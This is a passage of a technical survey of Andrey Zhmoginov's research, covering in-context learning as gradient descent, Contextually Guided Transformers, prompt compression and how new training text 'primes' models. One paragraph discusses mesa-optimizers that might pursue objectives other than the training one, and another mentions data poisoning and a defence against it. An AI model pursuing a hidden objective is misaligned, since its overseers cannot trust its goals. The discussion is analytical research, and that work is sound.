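which is the required subtraction. This is Proposition 1 of the paper, which covers inputs and targets of any length. The token for a new input x starts with −wx in place of y and ends with −(w + Δw)x, so reversing the sign gives the prediction. For logistic regression, which predicts classes instead of quantities, the paper cites the construction in HyperTransformer.

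Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.2. Gradient descent gives

Δw = −(0.2/2) × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = 1,

so it predicts 3 for an input of 3. In the attention layer, the new token is (3, 0). Its match scores with the two examples are 3 and 6, their values are −2 and −4, and its second entry becomes

0 + 0.1 × (−2 × 3 − 4 × 6) = −3.

Reversing the sign gives 3 again. The true answer is 6 because y is always twice x, so one step goes only halfway. The layer has also reduced the targets of the two examples from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, so a second identical layer would take the next step and predict 4.5.

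### What trained models do

To test whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on a stream of random regression problems, each with 10 examples whose inputs were lists of 10 numbers. They compared it with a layer they had built by hand, using the best step size, on 10,000 validation problems. The two layers had identical losses, and their predictions responded to changes in the input in almost exactly the same way. Because different algorithms can give the same answers, the researchers also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones, and an average of the two sets worked just as well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, both layers got worse together.

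In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved that the best possible single layer of linear self-attention takes exactly one gradient step when the inputs follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. With unequal spread, the step corrects for the difference. The layer still fits a straight-line rule for many kinds of curved relationship, probably because its design prevents anything more complex. The theorem confirms the experiment but also makes it less surprising, because a single linear layer can compute little else.

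Deeper models beat the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues introduced a variant called GD++, which also changes the inputs at every layer:

x ← x − γXXᵀx,

where the matrix X holds all the example inputs and γ is an extra adjustable number. The change evens out the directions in which the inputs vary, so that a single step size suits all of them better. GD++ matched the deeper models almost perfectly, but it had more freedom to do so. For a five-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues tuned a separate step size and a separate γ for each layer, and a simple average of the trained and hand-built weights no longer worked.

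GD++ has some support beyond the fit. According to Mahankali and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues proved in 2023 that training a deep linear transformer can come to rest at a generalised GD++, though this is not necessarily the best such point. The construction also explains why single layers show no sign of GD++. A layer changes its inputs and targets together, so only a later layer can benefit from the changed inputs.

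The match was weaker for ordinary transformers, which use softmax. A softmax layer with one head could not equal one gradient step. A second head brought it much closer by cancelling most of the distortion from softmax. The trained weights showed this cancellation, but the fit remained less precise than with linear attention. Softmax did help when inputs and targets came as separate tokens. In that case, a two-layer model learned to merge each pair in its first layer and take a gradient step in its second, and von Oswald and colleagues could only get this to work with softmax in the first layer.

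A larger objection is that these regression problems are unlike the prompts people give to language models. The toy models trained only on regression, and each prompt contained all the information they needed about the rule. A language model trains on ordinary text, so a few English words with their French translations mostly indicate which task to do, because the model has already learned the French. *Learning without training* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that giving the examples random labels does not dramatically reduce performance. A procedure that fitted the examples would learn the wrong labels.

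Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged much of this, writing that their findings probably explain only "a limited part of a complex process" and apply to small transformers and simple regression. Yet their hypothesis, like the title, is about transformers in general. Von Oswald later agreed in an online discussion that the paper explains only how attention-only transformers work on the simple problems studied, and was looking for a way to test the idea in pretrained models.

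The paper also calls its trained models mesa-optimizers. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained model that runs an optimization process. Such models concern safety researchers because they might pursue a different objective from the one used in training. The toy models reduce an error step by step as they run, but Hubinger's definition also requires a model to represent its objective explicitly. In the toy models, the squared-error step is built into the weights, with no separate objective that could be swapped out. The models also provide no evidence of goals about the outside world, since they only fit the numbers in the prompt.

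### Tests on larger models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked for the mechanism in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. In a model of that size, the key and query matrices in Proposition 1 would be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's have far fewer zeros. This difference is weaker evidence against the mechanism than it seems, because the construction fixes only the products of certain matrices, and matrices with few zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros.

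Their test with the order of the examples is more telling. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's output changed when Shen and colleagues shuffled eight examples. This rules out whole-batch gradient descent for this model, but not a version that takes the examples one at a time, which could depend on their order. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, the construction becomes such a procedure when each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models, and it may then never reach the best answer. Shen and colleagues also found that examples in the prompt changed LLaMA's output in different ways from actual gradient descent on the same examples. They called the equivalence of the two an open hypothesis.

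More recent evidence against the account comes from the 2026 version of *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, by Naim, Bolte and Asher. They trained standard 12-layer transformers on regression problems, starting with straight lines. On problems like those in training, the mean squared error was about 0.000009. When the coefficients of the lines could be twice as large, it rose to 0.04, an increase of more than 4,000-fold. Gradient descent from a starting weight of zero would have increased it only fourfold, because doubling the coefficients would double both the predictions and the errors. Naim and colleagues trace part of the failure to a final step that keeps the network's output within fixed limits, but a network trained without that step also failed. These are still regression models, but their design is much closer to a language model's than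 a single linear layer is. *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review published in August 2026, cites similar failures and describes the theory as unsettled even for the kinds of problem where in-context learning works.

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B on six text-classification tasks. They compared the models' answers with those of two simple classifiers that used the same examples: logistic regression, which learns by gradient descent, and nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the most similar examples. When the examples were relevant to the question, the language models behaved much like both classifiers, and slightly more like nearest neighbours. When the examples were less relevant, the language models did better than either classifier, probably by using what they already knew. On one sentiment test, GPT-4o-mini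 scored 92% with a single example, while both classifiers stayed below 75% even with 30.

The lean towards nearest neighbours doesn't count for much against gradient descent. A single gradient step from zero predicts

(η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x),

which is itself a vote weighted by similarity, as von Oswald and colleagues pointed out. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) combines the two ideas, proposing that softmax transformers may classify by gradient descent based on similarities between examples. Narnoli and Surdeanu also describe earlier studies that point in different directions. Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that rare examples influence language models more than common ones, as they would if the models learned from their errors. Fu and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers behave more like Newton's method, which reaches the answer in far fewer steps than gradient descent.

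Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extended the idea to prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and a score for each. They proved that attention can imitate policy gradient, a training method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, high-scoring examples received more attention and made new answers more like them. The theory predicts this, but a model that had only learned from its training text to copy good examples would do the same.

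## Language models at Google DeepMind, 2024 onwards

The most recent dated evidence that Zhmoginov is a research scientist at Google DeepMind is two papers from June 2025 that list the laboratory as Zhmoginov's affiliation. There are no known papers from 2026 and no sign of a job change. dblp's bibliography page for Max Vladymyrov, updated in November 2025, lists no joint paper with Zhmoginov after June 2025.

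Much of the recent work is about where a language model should hold new information. Information in the prompt is easy to change, but if a company puts the same long instructions before every question, the model has to process them, or at least attend to them, each time. Putting the information in the weights avoids this repeated computation, but it is harder to do and can have side effects.

### Contextually Guided Transformers

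In *Contextually Guided Transformers via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025), Zhmoginov, Lee and colleagues proposed turning the prompt into a change in the model's weights. Earlier methods used a second network to calculate this change from the prompt, much as HyperTransformer generated weights from labelled images. A Contextually Guided Transformer (CGT) calculates the change itself, without a second network.

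The network splits at a chosen layer. Up to that layer, each token carries two lists of numbers, x and y. The list x does the ordinary work of a transformer and depends only on earlier values of x. The list y draws on both, and by the chosen layer it has become a summary of all the text so far. After the split, only x continues. Before each later operation, the network uses the summary to adjust x:

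new x = x + L(y)R(y)ᵀx.

L(y) and R(y) are thin matrices, which makes this a low-rank adaptation. In the main experiment, x had 112 entries and each thin matrix had four columns, so an adjustment took 2 × 112 × 4 = 896 numbers instead of 112 × 112 = 12,544 (leaving out a small constant term). The network produces these 896 numbers by mixing 16 stored pairs of learned thin matrices, and the summary determines how much of each pair to use.

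In normal use the summary changes from token to token, and the adjustment changes with it. The saving comes from freezing the summary at the end of the prompt. If W is the next weight matrix, then

W(x + LRᵀx) = (W + WLRᵀ)x,

so with L and R fixed, one can calculate W + WLRᵀ once and use it as the new weights. The result is an ordinary transformer, specialised to the prompt, that needs neither the y lists nor the prompt itself.

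Freezing the summary works only if the network has been trained for it. Zhmoginov and colleagues cut each training sequence at a random point, froze the summary there, and ran the network on the rest without the first part. They trained the network to reduce both its error on this task and its usual error in predicting the next token, weighted equally. The summary was the network's only source of information about the first part, so it had to contain whatever helped predict the second.

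One would expect a summary of the context to change slowly, but in practice it jumped about between tokens, which made it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore added a penalty for change,

Σ ‖nₛ − nₛ₋₁‖²,

where nₛ is the summary at position s, scaled to length 1. A summary that never changed would avoid this penalty but would also be useless. A second penalty prevents that by pushing the summaries of different training sequences towards right angles with one another. The researchers arrived at the first penalty by simplifying a statistical model in which the summary is a random quantity whose nearby values are correlated. The full statistical model gave less accurate networks.

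The main test was an arithmetic puzzle. Each task has two hidden numbers, a and b, and each example gives two three-digit numbers, A and B, with the value of aA + bB rounded down. In one task from the paper, 154 and 709 give 7,058, while 648 and 011 give 5,920. Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 9 and b ≈ 8, so 526 and 187 should give 9 × 526 + 8 × 187 = 6,230, the answer listed. Because a and b are usually not whole numbers and the answers are rounded, two examples often don't fully determine the last digits.

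The table shows accuracy on the third and fourth examples of each task. For the "frozen" column, the researchers froze the summary after two examples and then removed those examples from the input. The last column gives the error when a simple linear formula estimates a and b from the summary.

| Model | Accuracy, examples in the input | Accuracy, frozen | Token-to-token change in summary | Error in estimating a and b |
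|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 77.7% | – | – | – |
| CGT, ordinary training | 79.0% | 15.3% | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| CGT, trained for freezing | 77.5% | 77.0% | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| CGT, trained for freezing, with smoothness penalties | 78.6% | 77.5% | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Training for freezing accounts for nearly all of the improvement, raising frozen accuracy from 15.3% to 77.0%. The frozen model does about as well without the examples as a standard transformer does with them. The penalties clearly make the summary smoother and easier to interpret. Zhmoginov and colleagues also credit them with better accuracy, but that gain is within the margin of error. For comparison, they copied a standard transformer's internal state after the examples into a run without examples, which reached at most 40.7% accuracy. A standard transformer therefore does not seem to gather information about the task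 in one place on its own.

They also used regression problems like those in the work on in-context gradient descent, with 16 numbers in each input. Networks frozen after 5 or 10 examples matched a standard transformer that had the same examples in its input. With 20 examples, the frozen networks matched it only when the summary came from the seventh of eight layers. The rule has 17 unknown numbers, so 5 or 10 examples leave much of it undetermined, while 20 nearly determine it. Working out the more exact rule presumably takes more layers.

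The results on ordinary text were weaker. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Adding a summary of 128 numbers to a small model lowered the loss from about 3.65 to 3.42. Widening x from 128 to 224 entries lowered it to about 3.25 but required more computation.

To test freezing, Zhmoginov and colleagues split 11,600 web texts after the first 100 tokens or so. The frozen model at first predicted the rest better than a model with no access to the opening, but after about 200 tokens it did worse, probably because the topic had changed. To replace a prompt, a frozen summary would have to work as well as keeping the prompt in the model's input, and the paper reports that comparison only for arithmetic and regression. Gradually updating the summary towards its latest value gave better predictions throughout, but the weights then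 change at every token, which removes the main saving.

The summary captured the topic of a text. Summaries of Wikipedia pages formed clusters by category, with some overlap between theoretical physics and mathematical identities. When the researchers gave the model a text about American abstract artists together with the summary of a physics page, words such as "theory" and "mechanics" became more likely. The clusters largely disappeared without the smoothness penalties.

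All of these networks are very small, with 6 to 12 layers, and the text sequences were at most 512 tokens long. Prompts that take a lot of computation to reprocess are far longer. A list of 128 numbers can hold two coefficients or a topic, but it is unknown whether such a summary could hold the details of a long document.

### Smaller models and shorter contexts

*Projectable Models* (Zhmoginov, Lee and Sandler, 2025) describes a way to generate a small specialised transformer from a large one. The user supplies a description of the task as a list of numbers, and each weight matrix W of the large model becomes a smaller matrix PWQ, where P and Q depend on the description. Each row and column of the small matrix is therefore a weighted mixture of several rows and columns of the large one. The method can generate a model for a new task without further training.

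The experiments used only image models. On artificial pictures of digits over patterned backgrounds, a generated model with 1.3 million weights had a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary model of the same size with the same task description in its input. The generated models roughly matched ordinary ones with four times as many weights on these pictures, and ones with 1.6 to 2.5 times as many on photographs. The method can't be applied directly to an existing large model, which must first be trained further. This training did not make the large model worse.

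Two other papers keep the context outside the weights but compress it. *MELODI* (2024), which Zhmoginov co-wrote, processes a long text in short windows. Several layers pass a compressed short-term memory from one window to the next, and a middle layer adds a more compressed record of each window to a long-term memory.

Zhmoginov was third author of *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2025), which examined a method that trains a model to compress its prompt into a few special "gist" tokens. The method worked for instructions of about 20 tokens but failed on longer texts, even when there were as many gist tokens as original tokens and no information had to be lost. Averaging neighbouring tokens' internal values did better on most tests. The researchers then combined the two ideas in a method called GistPool, which outperformed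 both.

### What one new text does to a model

Adding information to a model's weights by ordinary training can change its answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect, which they call priming, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. Chen Sun, the paper's first and corresponding author, appears to have led the study. Zhmoginov is third of its eight authors, and Sandler is last. The paper was a spotlight presentation at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference.

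Sun and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to produce 1,320 short texts. Each contains one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods, and the texts range from true statements to scrambled words. One says that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. For each text, the researchers started a separate training run and included the text in 20 to 40 consecutive steps. They then gave the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as one about the colour of sand, and calculated

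priming score = average of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before).

After training on the text about joy, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The effect was much weaker when the opening was on a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

Sun and colleagues compared eight possible predictors of priming, including the text's length and readability. The keyword's probability in its text before training correlated most consistently with priming. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was above that. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after as few as three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart. The relationship was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, which is another difference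 between in-context learning and gradient descent.

It is unclear why surprise has this effect. Learning an unlikely word may require a larger change to the model, which then also affects its output in other contexts. Priming rose with memorisation of the text during the first few steps in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

The first remedy, called "stepping stones", rewrites the text so that related words lead up to the surprising one. For instance, a text stating that ripe bananas are vermilion first describes them as bright red-orange. Sun and colleagues tried this on the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statement. The drop in priming is evidence that surprise causes it. Rewriting changes other things about a text too, but in PaLM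 2, rewriting without stepping stones reduced priming less.

The researchers found the second remedy by accident, while checking whether a small share of the weight changes would be enough to store a new text. Keeping only the largest 15% preserved both the memory and the priming, but keeping the next largest 15% instead reduced the priming. So they reversed the usual practice, cancelling the largest 8% of the changes and keeping the rest. In PaLM 2, the median priming score fell by 96%, while the model retained the text and predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. *How New Data Pollutes LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (2024), an earlier workshop version, reports reductions of 50% to 95% across the models.

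The second remedy is more effective in PaLM 2, but nobody knows why it works. The study also covers only 12 keywords and mostly adds one text at a time, whereas real updates add many. In an initial test with pairs of texts on different themes, neither text changed the priming caused by the other. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that Zhmoginov also co-wrote, found that selective weight updates could largely erase the effects of false facts. It suggested using such updates against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful text in a model's training data.

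### Public statements on AI

Zhmoginov has no known talks, interviews, posts or signed letters about AI risk, alignment or governance. The 2025 paper on new data discusses safety and describes hallucinations as "one of the main roadblocks to Safe AI", but it has eight authors.
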